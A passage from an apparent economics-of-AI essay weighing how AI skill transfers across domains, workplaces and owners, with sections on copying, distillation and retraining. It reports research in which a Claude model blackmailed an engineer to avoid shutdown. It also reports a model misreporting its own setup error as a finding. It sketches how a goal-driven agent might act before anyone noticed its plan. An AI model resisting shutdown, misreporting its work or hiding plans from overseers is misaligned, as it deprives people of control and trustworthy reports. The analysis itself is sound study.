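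Those models differed in many ways, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each. One copy was trained on mathematics, one on code, and one on subjects that depend more on knowledge and judgement. Training on mathematics helped with code, and training on code helped with mathematics, but neither helped with law, finance or medicine. Training on the knowledge-heavy subjects helped somewhat with mathematics and code. Hu and colleagues think skill transfers where the reasoning has a similar structure. Solutions in mathematics and code follow definite logical steps, whereas a legal question may require weighing conflicting evidence.

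The starting model also matters. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems: the Qwen model that Huan and colleagues had used and one of Google's Gemma models. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Because the problems were the same, the relationship between mathematics and other subjects can't explain this difference by itself.

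Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. They represent answering a question as two steps, choosing a strategy and carrying it out. Training on mathematics favours the strategies that work in mathematics, and the new preferences spill over to questions that look similar to the model. In an idealised limit, the chance that the trained model picks a strategy that works on a new question is

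P(chosen strategy works) = P₀(favoured and works) ÷ P₀(favoured)

where P₀ is the original model's probability of choosing a strategy of that kind on the new question, and the favoured strategies are the ones that the training supports most.

Suppose that on a new question the original model would use strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and that training on mathematics favours A and B equally. The trained model drops C and keeps A and B in their old proportions, so it uses B 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 37.5% of the time. If only B works on this question, training has raised the chance of using the right strategy from 30% to 37.5%, but if only C works, that chance has fallen from 20% to zero. The effect depends on the new task and on how often the original model uses each strategy, so the same training can help one model and harm another.

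To see whether real models behave like this, Cheng and colleagues compared the Qwen model's answers to 240 questions before and after the training, with 16 answers to each question. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16. The original model may have used some of these strategies too rarely for them to appear in 16 answers.

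*Gym-V* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that learn to play games and solve visual puzzles. Training did the most harm when it taught a default strategy that worked in one game but was wrong in another. Training on a broad category of puzzles carried over better than training on a narrow one.

Mathematics seems to be an unusually good subject to train on. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a model in each of four domains and tested it in the other three. Nine of the twelve combinations improved on the original model. Mathematics was the strongest domain to train in and the hardest to improve by training in another, while writing database queries was the most isolated. In *ROSS* (2026), training a larger Qwen model further on mathematics improved every score measured outside mathematics. Applying the same method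 to code preserved the model's other abilities without improving them.

In these experiments, training in one domain often improves performance in others, but usually by less than in the training domain, and it can make performance worse. This rules out both the view that every ability needs completely separate work and the view that there is only one ability to improve. As in the studies of memory training, transfer depends a good deal on how similar the tasks are. The models were small compared with the leading ones, which might behave differently.

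Even this kind of experiment doesn't fully separate transfer from broad training. The Qwen model had already learned from text about programming, science and medicine before its training on mathematics. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments for AI, links the strong transfer between mathematics, code and science to their heavy presence in that earlier text. Reinforcement learning may mainly draw out knowledge that was already there. Abstract logic puzzles, which are rarer in the text, showed minimal benefit across domains. A stricter experiment would exclude one domain from a model's training from the start, then test how well or how quickly the model handled it. This would be expensive, and removing every trace of a subject such as law from billions of pages would be hard.

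### Advanced mathematics and simple pictures

The leading models have very uneven abilities, which makes them a good test of whether ability in one domain carries over to others. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions two mathematical achievements of 2026. One is AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The other is a formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in the proof-checking program Lean. The paper's own exam includes questions such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

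The exam has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues gave it to 18 models. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and they succeeded at least once on every group. When the researchers counted a group as solved only if a model was consistently right across repeated tries and all four variants, those five averaged 85.8%. So the models mostly had the ability but didn't always use it.

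Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with questions about text and symbols. This suggests that the missing skill is perception rather than reasoning, and that a model that misreads a picture can't easily correct the mistake by reasoning longer.

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and a failure would seem absurd to a human reader. The exam therefore can't show how often models fail at simple tasks in general. The 73% also depends partly on how many visual questions passed this selection.

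But other tests also point to perception. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual reasoning tasks, and attributed 53% to perception and 5% to abstract reasoning. Most of the rest were failures to infer something that the picture implied but didn't show. On 85 visual questions in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1%, and the best of six models, GPT-5.5, got 10.6%. Claude Fable 5, which was very good at reasoning and coding, got 3.5%. Stronger models have come out since, but Fable 5 is still an example of how uneven a model's abilities can be.

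Visual perception is made up of multiple abilities. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides it into 21, and GPT-6 Astra was the outright leader in only 11 of them. For example, it scored lower at perceiving colour than a model with a lower overall score.

An AI model can learn to prove theorems from text without learning to see well. We tend to expect otherwise because people learn to see and count long before they learn advanced mathematics, so a person who could make progress on the Navier–Stokes problem could certainly count coffee mugs. The results show only that skill in mathematics didn't come with good vision, not that AI can't learn to see well.

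Premise 2 depends less on whether a single ability underlies the others than on whether an AI system has the abilities its plans require. Epoch expects models to keep improving quite generally even if the contingent explanation is right, as long as developers can keep paying for data and computing power. Premise 2 would then hold for domains that developers had trained for, but would be doubtful in others.

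If ability carries over poorly between domains, that may not limit an agent with strange goals very much. A system whose goal is to make paperclips needs metallurgy, accounting and programming, and developers have commercial reasons to teach it all of these whatever its goal turns out to be. It would have more trouble with a plan that depended on a skill few customers ask for, such as judging by eye whether an old wire-bending machine is worth repairing.

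## What an AI must learn about each particular setting

A system that knew metallurgy, accounting and programming would still have a lot to learn when it started work at a particular paperclip factory. It wouldn't know which supplier delivers late, which machine jams in damp weather, or that the accounts department only answers requests from the manager's assistant. Becker would class learning these things as specific training. The AI counterpart of specific human capital is knowledge of one organisation's code, people, habits and unwritten standards.

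Lazear doubted that knowledge of a particular workplace could be worth much to a worker. If he is right, an AI system that is good at planning should be nearly as useful in a new workplace as in its old one. If he is wrong, premise 2 of the reply from intelligence must be qualified to say that ability carries over to a new setting only after a period of learning.

### Knowledge of time and place

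The economist Friedrich Hayek thought people badly underrated local knowledge. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued against central economic planning on the grounds that planners would lack "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty steamers and an estate agent who knows little except temporary opportunities. He wrote that knowing a machine is idle can be as useful to society as knowing a better technique. He also pointed out how much people have to learn in any job after their formal training.

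A central authority can't get this knowledge just by asking everyone to send it in. Circumstances keep changing, so a report may be out of date when it arrives. Statistics also lump together things that differ in location, quality and other ways, and a decision may depend on those differences. A table might record that a factory has four wire-bending machines. The foreman knows that one runs properly only when a certain operator is on shift, but nobody would think to report this until someone wanted to run all four at once.

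Hayek had in mind officials who could read only so many reports. An AI system can read far more, so people would need to summarise less, but it can't read what nobody recorded. Hayek's solution was to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who would learn what he needed to know about the wider economy from prices. An organisation can try something similar with an AI system by giving it an account, access to the files and a job to do.

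### Epoch's tests of its own work

In autumn 2026, Epoch AI tested whether models could do the work of its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, held in October, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

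Epoch graded AI models' work on its tasks against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work, with 100% meaning that it could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements and Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it. The best models did fairly well at coding and data analysis but worse at open-ended tasks that needed judgement.

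*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November on six newer models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

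Epoch drops tasks that models can already do, which makes the failure on every task a little less striking. It removed a basic chart-making task from the October round after finding that Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates basic chart-making in its daily work.

If both models started with the same context, a difference in available local information doesn't explain the 17-point gap, though one model may have used that information better. The models may also differ in skills that the index averages together. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports such a difference between the previous two leaders. GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall and set a record in mathematics, but was three points behind in software engineering.

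Under Lazear's model, organisations that weight skills differently might rank the same two AIs differently, and this seems to happen. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on 206 professional tasks in fields from chip design to law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, despite being bad at software engineering. So a model can do better in one setting than in another because the work is different, even if neither setting has any secrets.

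### Missing knowledge or missing skill

Epoch didn't design its tests to separate a lack of local knowledge from a lack of general skill, but some of the failures are easy to classify. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text other models could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Anyone who understood the experiment should have spotted the mistake without knowing anything about Epoch, so this was a failure of general skill.

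Other failures could be of either kind. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to learn from, but it still produced a cluttered chart where an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple one. Perhaps it missed an unwritten house standard. But a chart too crowded with information to read would be bad anywhere, so the failure may instead be one of general design skill.

The data-centre result fits the local explanation better. A good contractor has the general skills for a job but knows less than an employee about how the organisation likes it done, so a model at a contractor's level might mainly lack that knowledge. Another possible explanation is that Epoch expects less of contractors.

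The change between October and November points the other way. The score of Anthropic's leading model rose from 65% to 82%, closing about half of the gap to 100%. If the two rounds used similar tasks and gave similar context, the newer model improved without being told more about Epoch, and a more skilful model could overcome about half of Fable 5.1's shortfall. Some of that skill may have been the ability to work out Epoch's standards from the same examples, which is how a fast learner is supposed to make up for missing knowledge.

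The tests are also harsh in that they gave models a new employee's context but graded them by an established employee's standard, with no chance to ask a question or try again. Few people would pass such a test in their first week. The scores therefore measure how useful a model is on arrival, not how quickly it would learn from colleagues.

An earlier trial did allow feedback. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article he had already written himself. He supplied the data, told it to study the style of earlier articles, and gave it about forty comments over two rounds. The model fixed some problems, such as missing graphs and links, but others appeared, and Ho decided he would rather rewrite the piece from scratch. He blamed the model's weak data analysis and graph-making, and said it had too little context about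 his preferences.

Ho also had an AI rebuild the website for a complicated economic model from the published paper and the original site's documentation. The site worked, but many of its predictions were far from the real model's. Nearly everything the AI needed was in writing, so the errors look like a lack of skill. The trial dates from February and current AI models are much better, so it is more useful for showing how the two kinds of failure mix than for judging what AI can do now.

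Freelance work offers a rough check on how much inside knowledge matters, because freelancers are outsiders too. The Remote Labor Index, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional did. According to Import AI (2026), the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, when Fable 5 set the record. If inside knowledge were the main thing models lacked, they should have come much closer to the freelancers, who didn't have it either. But many of the projects involve 3D design, architecture or video, where poor vision is a serious handicap, and freelancers can usually ask a client what they meant.

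Private software is a harder test of local knowledge. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) took ten tasks from companies' unpublished code, on matters such as billing and tax, where each company has its own rules and coding conventions. The best-performing model, Fable 5.1, solved the task in 38.8% of attempts. That is low for a leading model, but without results on equally difficult tasks in familiar public code, we can't tell how much of the difficulty came from those rules and conventions.

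Lack of general skill seems to explain more of the failures in these tests than lack of local knowledge does. This may be partly because people choose test tasks that an outsider could at least attempt, and leave out jobs that depend on knowing, for example, which managers aren't speaking to each other.

### Agents inside OpenAI

An AI developer should find it easier than most organisations to teach a model about its workplace, since it can give its own models whatever access and training it likes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is therefore a useful comparison. When staff gave the company's agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 23% without help in March and an estimated 46% in October. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished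 models for users.

Both kinds of task are inside OpenAI, so unfamiliarity with the company in general can't explain the 54-point difference. One kind may still depend more on local knowledge than the other. A training run that is going wrong probably looks much the same in any laboratory, whereas new serving code has to fit a large private system with its own history. It's also possible that writing the code is harder. The doubling since March is equally hard to interpret, because OpenAI could have improved the models, the instructions that staff give them, or both.

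*OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) makes clear that the 46% success rate covers only work that people chose to delegate. Researchers probably keep the jobs that would take longest to explain, which are the ones where local knowledge matters most. The success rate for all two-to-four-hour tasks could be much lower.

### Documents, notes and further training

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it has to get any information about a particular workplace that wasn't in its training data some other way. The simplest way is to put documents in its context, the text it can read while it works. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the price of Fable 5.2 as $8 per million tokens of input. A token is a word or part of a word, and a million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words.

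At that price, the model can read a staff handbook of 150,000 words for about $1.60. A new employee paid $50 an hour who took ten hours to read it would cost $500. But the employee reads it only once, while the model has to reread it for each new task, so after a little over 300 tasks the model has cost more. Discounts for repeated text can lower the model's cost, and using agents that reread everything at each step of a task can raise it.

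Total spending can be much larger because agents also write, test and start again. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the highest spending at $23,000 a day.

When the answer is in the documents, the best models now usually find it. The analyst firm Signal65 reports that Fable 5.1 finished 276 of 280 multi-step jobs, counting only jobs it got entirely right. When the documents didn't contain the answer to a question, Fable 5.1 invented one 0.7% of the time, compared with 7.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that recognises when the documents lack some piece of local knowledge can ask somebody for it.

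Models still misread company rules, and in similar ways. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* compared cases in which two models from different developers failed the same task. In 71% of those cases, the models shared at least one identical error, against a baseline of 30%. Toloka, which sells data for training AI, concludes that the models have common blind spots in reading company policy. If so, better models should fix the problem. But a policy can also be ambiguous on paper and clear to employees who have seen how managers apply it. Models would then make the same mistake because they all lack that experience, and reading the policy more carefully wouldn't help.

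A model can also keep notes, writing down what it learned from one task and reading it at the start of the next. Having Fable 5.2 read two thousand tokens of notes would cost less than two cents each time, and Ho's forty comments would easily fit in that space. Writing useful notes is harder. If GPT-6 Astra had recorded its conclusion from the experiment with the text limit, it would have left later runs a false statement about other models and no warning about the setting that caused it. Even accurate notes only help a model that can act on them, and Ho's comments didn't save the draft they were about.

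Further training builds the knowledge into the parameters, so the model doesn't have to reread it. But training usually needs far more examples than one workplace can offer. Hu and colleagues used 40,000 problems for each copy of their small model, a thousand times the number of comments Ho wrote. Training can also damage other abilities, as it did when Huan and colleagues taught a model mathematics by imitation. Circumstances also change, as Hayek stressed. When a supplier closes, an organisation can correct a line in a file in a minute, but correcting the parameters means training the model again and checking that nothing else has got worse.

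### Learning on the job

People don't have to choose between these methods, because they keep learning as they work. AI researchers call this ability continual learning. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel gives current AI's lack of this ability as his main reason for expecting slower progress. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast by doing jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. Their work was mediocre, and he had no good way to make them better. A human assistant might also start badly, but would improve.

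Patel argued that people are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and find small improvements as they practise. He compared working with a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next, who has to play from those instructions alone. No student would learn to play well this way, however often the teacher rewrote the instructions. He found that a model could pick up his preferences during a long session, but it lost them when the session ended.

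The comparison supports Patel's argument best for skills that people can't put into words, such as an editor's sense of which clip will interest listeners. The editor may be unable to give a rule and have to correct one choice after another. But much local knowledge can be put into words. "The north depot floods in winter" is a complete lesson, and the next student can use it as well as the first.

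Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

Mathematics requires almost no local knowledge. A theorem is the same everywhere, and a computer can check a proof without information about who wrote it or why. So the advance in mathematics is good evidence of general skill but little direct evidence of how well a model would learn the ways of a particular workplace. It could matter indirectly if AI systems become good enough at AI research to invent a better method of continual learning. That would solve the problem Patel described in 2025, but it wouldn't mean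 he was wrong to see one.

### What a fast learner can and can't speed up

Someone defending the reply from intelligence can accept that local knowledge is necessary but argue that a fast enough learner will acquire it with little effort. There is good evidence that models are becoming fast learners. ARC-AGI-3, the latest in the series of puzzle tests mentioned earlier, puts a system into small games without telling it the rules. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the test's organisers report that the model used its actions more efficiently than their human baseline on 96% of the levels.

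Epoch found something similar with a commercial card game, *Slay the Spire*. The original is nearly ten years old and models have learned a lot about it, so Epoch also tested them on a sequel released in 2026. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games in the original and 35% in the sequel, where the hardest setting is easier. Top human players win about 85% and 95%, respectively. The model was far behind them in both games, but no further behind in the one it had learned less about.

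Games are unusually easy places to learn. A player sees the result of each move at once, can start again after losing, and can find out the rules by playing. In a factory, it may take a week to see whether a repair has worked. Suppose a person needs ten weeks of thought and twenty such trials, one after another, to find out why a machine jams, for a total of 30 weeks. An agent that thinks a hundred times as fast but needs the same trials will take 20.1 weeks, because it saves time only on the thinking. If it is also clever enough to learn as much from five trials as the person did from twenty, it will take 5.1 weeks.

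When trials are slow, intelligence helps most by reducing how many the agent needs. The agent can choose more informative trials or use records of similar machines. It can also save time by running several trials at once if the factory has machines to spare. But if it needs even one trial, it has to wait for that trial to finish. Some facts show up only rarely, such as how a depot copes with a once-in-a-decade flood. The agent can estimate these from maps and engineering, but it will be less sure than someone who has seen one there.

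Unwritten knowledge is often easier to get than knowledge that requires trials. Ten minutes with the foreman might save the agent all five weeks. Where people can't explain what they do, an agent might learn by watching them, and it could watch many people at once if the organisation lets it. As organisations record their meetings and their staff's screens, more of the knowledge Hayek thought nobody could collect may become available. The agent would still have to work out which details mattered, but better judgement helps with that.

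People also have reasons to withhold some knowledge. A worker who teaches an AI system to do the job, for example, may lose the extra pay that specific training brings. A supplier won't reveal the lowest price it would accept. A clever agent can sometimes infer what people don't tell it, for example from the supplier's past bids. Otherwise it needs people's trust or permission, which it can't get just by learning quickly.

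As with the city's buses, the need to learn about each setting limits an agent more when its plans are short. A system that meant to make paperclips for decades would lose little by spending five weeks on a jamming machine. The same delay could ruin a plan that had to succeed before anyone noticed it, and asking the foreman for help might reveal the plan. An agent with little time would do better to work in the organisation that already employs it, where it has the files and knows which machine jams.

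## Copying, ownership and retraining of AI skill

A rival paperclip maker that wanted the foreman's skill would have to hire him, and he could refuse. Becker argued that people own their skills automatically, because nobody can use a skill without the permission of the person who has it, whereas inventors need patents or secrecy to protect a process. He was answering an old argument that firms in competitive markets have no reason to train anyone. It compared training workers to developing a process that can't be patented or kept secret, since competitors benefit from both without paying. Becker thought the comparison was misleading because it overlooked the worker's control over the skill.

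This isn't true of AI, because a model's abilities are stored in its parameters, which are learned numbers kept in a computer file. Anyone who has the file and the hardware to run it can use the skill, whether they trained the model, bought it or stole it. The developer may have a legal right to stop them but, like a patent holder, has to enforce it. A model can refuse a request, but usually because its developer trained it to, so refusing doesn't give the model control over its own skill. AI skill is therefore more like Becker's unprotected process than the foreman's knowledge of his machines.

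### Why developers pay for general skill

In Becker's theory, trainees pay for general training because they collect the return. AI developers pay for their models' training for the same reason, and they make it about as general as they can. A model has no wage for other firms to bid up, so its owner can keep what it earns.

Copying makes general skill even more attractive to the owner. A machinist whose skills are useful in a thousand firms can work in only one or two at a time, but copies of a model can work in all of them at once. Suppose a model costs 1,000 to train, and each copy does work worth 5 a year using computing power that costs 3. One copy would take 500 years to earn back the training cost, while a thousand copies would take six months.

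The developer earns this return only while it can keep rivals from using the model. If a rival obtains the file and charges 3.1 a year for each copy, the developer has to match that price, and a thousand copies will take ten years to pay for the training. The model will be out of date long before then. Becker similarly counted what a firm learns about its employees' talents as a specific investment if the firm can keep it from other firms. A secret model is specific to its developer in the same way, even though it would be just as productive elsewhere. It stops being specific if the file leaks.

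Some developers publish the file themselves. Huan and colleagues could experiment on one of Alibaba's Qwen models because Alibaba lets anyone download it. A developer that does this gives up most of the margin in the example, so it presumably expects to gain another way, such as by selling computing power or drawing customers from a rival that charges. It can't take the model back once people have downloaded it.

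Becker's account of specific training fits AI better. Suppose a bank wants a developer to train a model on the bank's procedures, and the developer will keep the trained model. If the developer later withdraws it, the bank loses what it paid for. If the bank leaves, the developer has a model that nobody else wants. Because each side can hurt the other by leaving, we might expect them to share the cost of training, as Becker expected firms and workers to do. The bank could avoid the problem by writing its procedures in notes, which it could give to another developer's model the next day.

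### What a copy needs in order to run

Copying a file doesn't take it away from anyone, but running it uses computing power that could be doing something else. Levinthal and Wu (2024), in *Corporate Strategy*, study how firms should move limited-capacity resources between uses. They think a firm's capabilities often have limited capacity because they depend on particular people. Honda's skill at building engines, for instance, depends on a set of engineers and managers who know the company well. An AI's skill can be copied, so the limit is the hardware needed to run it.

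Levinthal and Wu compare leaving a resource where it is, moving it to another use inside the firm, and letting another firm have it. Both moves have adjustment costs, and letting another firm have the resource also has the cost of making a deal.

Suppose a company's computers earn 100 by running a model for its own research. Running the model in a new product would earn 120, less 5 for adjustment, which leaves 115. Another firm would pay 130 for the computers, but adjustment and the deal would cost 10 each, which leaves 110. The company should therefore move the computers to the new product and give up using them for research. It could use the model file in all three places, though, if it had enough computers and didn't mind the other firm having a copy. The cost of running one more copy is therefore the value of whatever else the computers could have done.

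For the same reason, a stolen model is of little use to a thief who has no suitable computers. If an agent copied itself ten times without more hardware, the ten copies would share the same computing power. They could work on different jobs, but they couldn't do ten times as much thinking. This supports the claim, made in the reply from intelligence, that agents who want more cognitive capability will also want hardware and energy.

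A copy may also lack things that made the original useful. Levinthal and Wu describe a marketing manager who could do the same job at another firm but might do it less well without familiar colleagues. A copied model would likewise come without the first owner's records or access to people and accounts. Someone who stole a model would get its knowledge of metallurgy, but the model wouldn't know which of the first owner's machines jams in damp weather unless the owner had trained it on that information.

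Owners can profit from a resource without handing it over. Levinthal and Wu point out that Amazon and Microsoft entered cloud computing by selling access to their computing networks, not by selling off part of them. Many AI developers do the same with their best models. Customers send requests and get answers, but never receive the model file.

### Learning from a rival's answers

A model's answers can pass on its skill. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer needs enough of these outputs for training, but doesn't need the stronger model's parameters.

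In Huan and colleagues' imitation experiment, a model trained to imitate a larger one got better at mathematics but worse at some other things. Copying the larger model's file would have preserved all its abilities. But distillation, unlike copying, lets a developer train one model on the outputs of several others and try to combine their strengths.

American officials think this is happening on a very large scale. In a joint advisory on distillation published on 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese AI companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, in breach of the American developers' terms of use. The agencies accept that distillation itself is a legitimate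 and useful technique.

In *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, Stan (2026) reports that the advisory lists the models each company targeted. The agencies believe the companies tried to take the best abilities of each American model. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and conclude that it made developing a leading model much faster and cheaper.

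The accusation wasn't new. In written testimony to a US House committee, Mahmood cited a February memo in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling American models. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied earlier accusations and said, according to TechRadar, that Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property.

It is harder to say how much of the Chinese companies' progress came from distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's separate figures on campaigns against Claude measure distillation's overall role in China's AI sector.

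The billions of tokens the companies took don't show how much distillation helped them. The low cost of DeepSeek's models doesn't settle the question either, since either distillation or good engineering could have made them cheap. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the rival's outputs and compare the two. A company accused of distillation could run this test but would have little reason to publish the results.

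Rivals can also steal trade secrets, a more traditional method. In 2024, the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Knowing how to build a model is less immediately useful than having one, but it can make the next model cheaper to build.

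### Whether ability survives a change of aims

A new owner may want to change how a model behaves as well as whom it works for. The easiest way to redirect a model is to give it new instructions, which leaves its parameters, and therefore its skill, unchanged. Further training can change its behaviour more deeply, but it also changes the parameters, so the model might lose planning skill even if that skill would be just as useful for the new aim.

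Some of the best evidence comes from attempts to make models behave better. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to retrain five small, openly available models. They targeted ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, power-seeking and agreeing with users who are wrong. The agents proposed training methods, tested each for about 30 minutes on a single processor, and built on the ones that worked. On all ten problems, the leading method also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen.

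Chen and colleagues measured how the best method for each problem affected three abilities. Scores on 300 general-knowledge questions stayed level or rose in eight of ten cases. School arithmetic scores stayed level or rose in seven, but fell by 10 points in the model trained not to exploit loopholes in its goals. Scores for following precise instructions fell in all ten cases, by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of them.

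The training probably made the models worse at following instructions, although no single drop in score was large enough to rule out chance. The tests were short, and a method failed the check only if a score dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points. But all ten scores fell, and the chance of that would be roughly 1 in 1,000 if the training had no real effect on this ability. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because several of the ten results came from the same starting model, but even counting only the five separate models, the chance would be 1 in 32.

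The drop in instruction-following scores may not reflect a loss of skill, though. A model may still be able to follow instructions but do so less often, and the score can't distinguish this from a lost ability. The steadier results for knowledge and arithmetic suggest that the models retained most of what they had learned.

The researchers also threw out any method that clearly damaged one of the three abilities, so their results come from the methods that did least harm. Changing behaviour without damaging ability seems to take some care. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten problems. For three of those seven, no idea both passed the ability check and improved every behaviour test. The 28 researchers had no chance to revise their ideas, while the AI agents could try about 150 methods.

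In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours. The best attempt used only about 2,400 examples and produced a model that scored 65% on simulated tests of behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full training. Redirecting a model can therefore take far fewer resources than creating one, and a less capable model can redirect a more capable one.

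### How far the new behaviour spreads

Retraining can preserve a model's skill but still fail to give the new owner what they want, because its behavior may change only in situations like those it trained on. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, putting Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could pursue a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table shows how often it misbehaved after different kinds of training.

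| Further training | Size in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

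The last kind of training was the least like the test, because the AI in the examples only advised people who had a decision to make. Yet it worked as well as 28 times as much training on scenarios resembling the test, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment of behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave.

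Training on the test scenarios could also make a model seem better behaved than it was. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training. In one scenario, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story wasn't called Claude, perhaps because some of its good behaviour was tied to the Claude character.

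By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was still pessimistic about this kind of training. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because Kutasov and colleagues were describing the methods that had worked best.

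Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes it harder to tell whether retraining has changed a model's aims or only how it behaves when people are likely to check. Someone who acquires and retrains a model might get nearly all of its skill but much less control over what it does in unfamiliar situations.

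Kutasov and colleagues tracked behaviour rather than ability, but one of their examples suggests that a model can stop choosing a harmful plan while still being able to find it. After the training on advice, the model still listed blackmail as an option and worked out that the evidence in the emails could destroy the engineer's marriage. It then rejected the idea as unethical and decided to comply with the shutdown.

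These experiments changed how models behaved in certain respects, but none gave a model an entirely new final goal, and it isn't clear that current models have final goals at all. The evidence suggests that a model's abilities can survive fairly large changes in behaviour if its trainers take care to preserve them. A complete change of goal might damage those abilities more, especially if it required much more training.

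### A less secure advantage

If skill can be transferred between owners, an agent can acquire it more easily, but others can also acquire the agent's skill more easily. The foreman can bargain with a rival factory because the factory can't get his skill without hiring him. An AI agent can't rely on the same bargaining power if other people have its parameters or see enough of its work.

How much this matters depends on the agent's goal. Suppose an agent has a planning skill of 10 and its rivals have 6, but the rivals then learn from its outputs and reach 9. An agent that only wanted to see theorems proved would lose nothing, and might benefit from its rivals' proofs. An agent that had to outwit those rivals to get steel would have its lead cut from 4 to 1, even though it was as capable as before. It could protect its lead by doing less work where others could see it, but then it would earn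 less.

An agent might welcome copies of itself that shared its goal, if there were enough hardware to run them. A retrained copy, however, could be a rival with almost the same abilities. Anyone who had a copy could also run it in private to learn how the original was likely to behave. Retraining the original might leave its skill almost intact, but that skill would no longer serve the agent's old goal.

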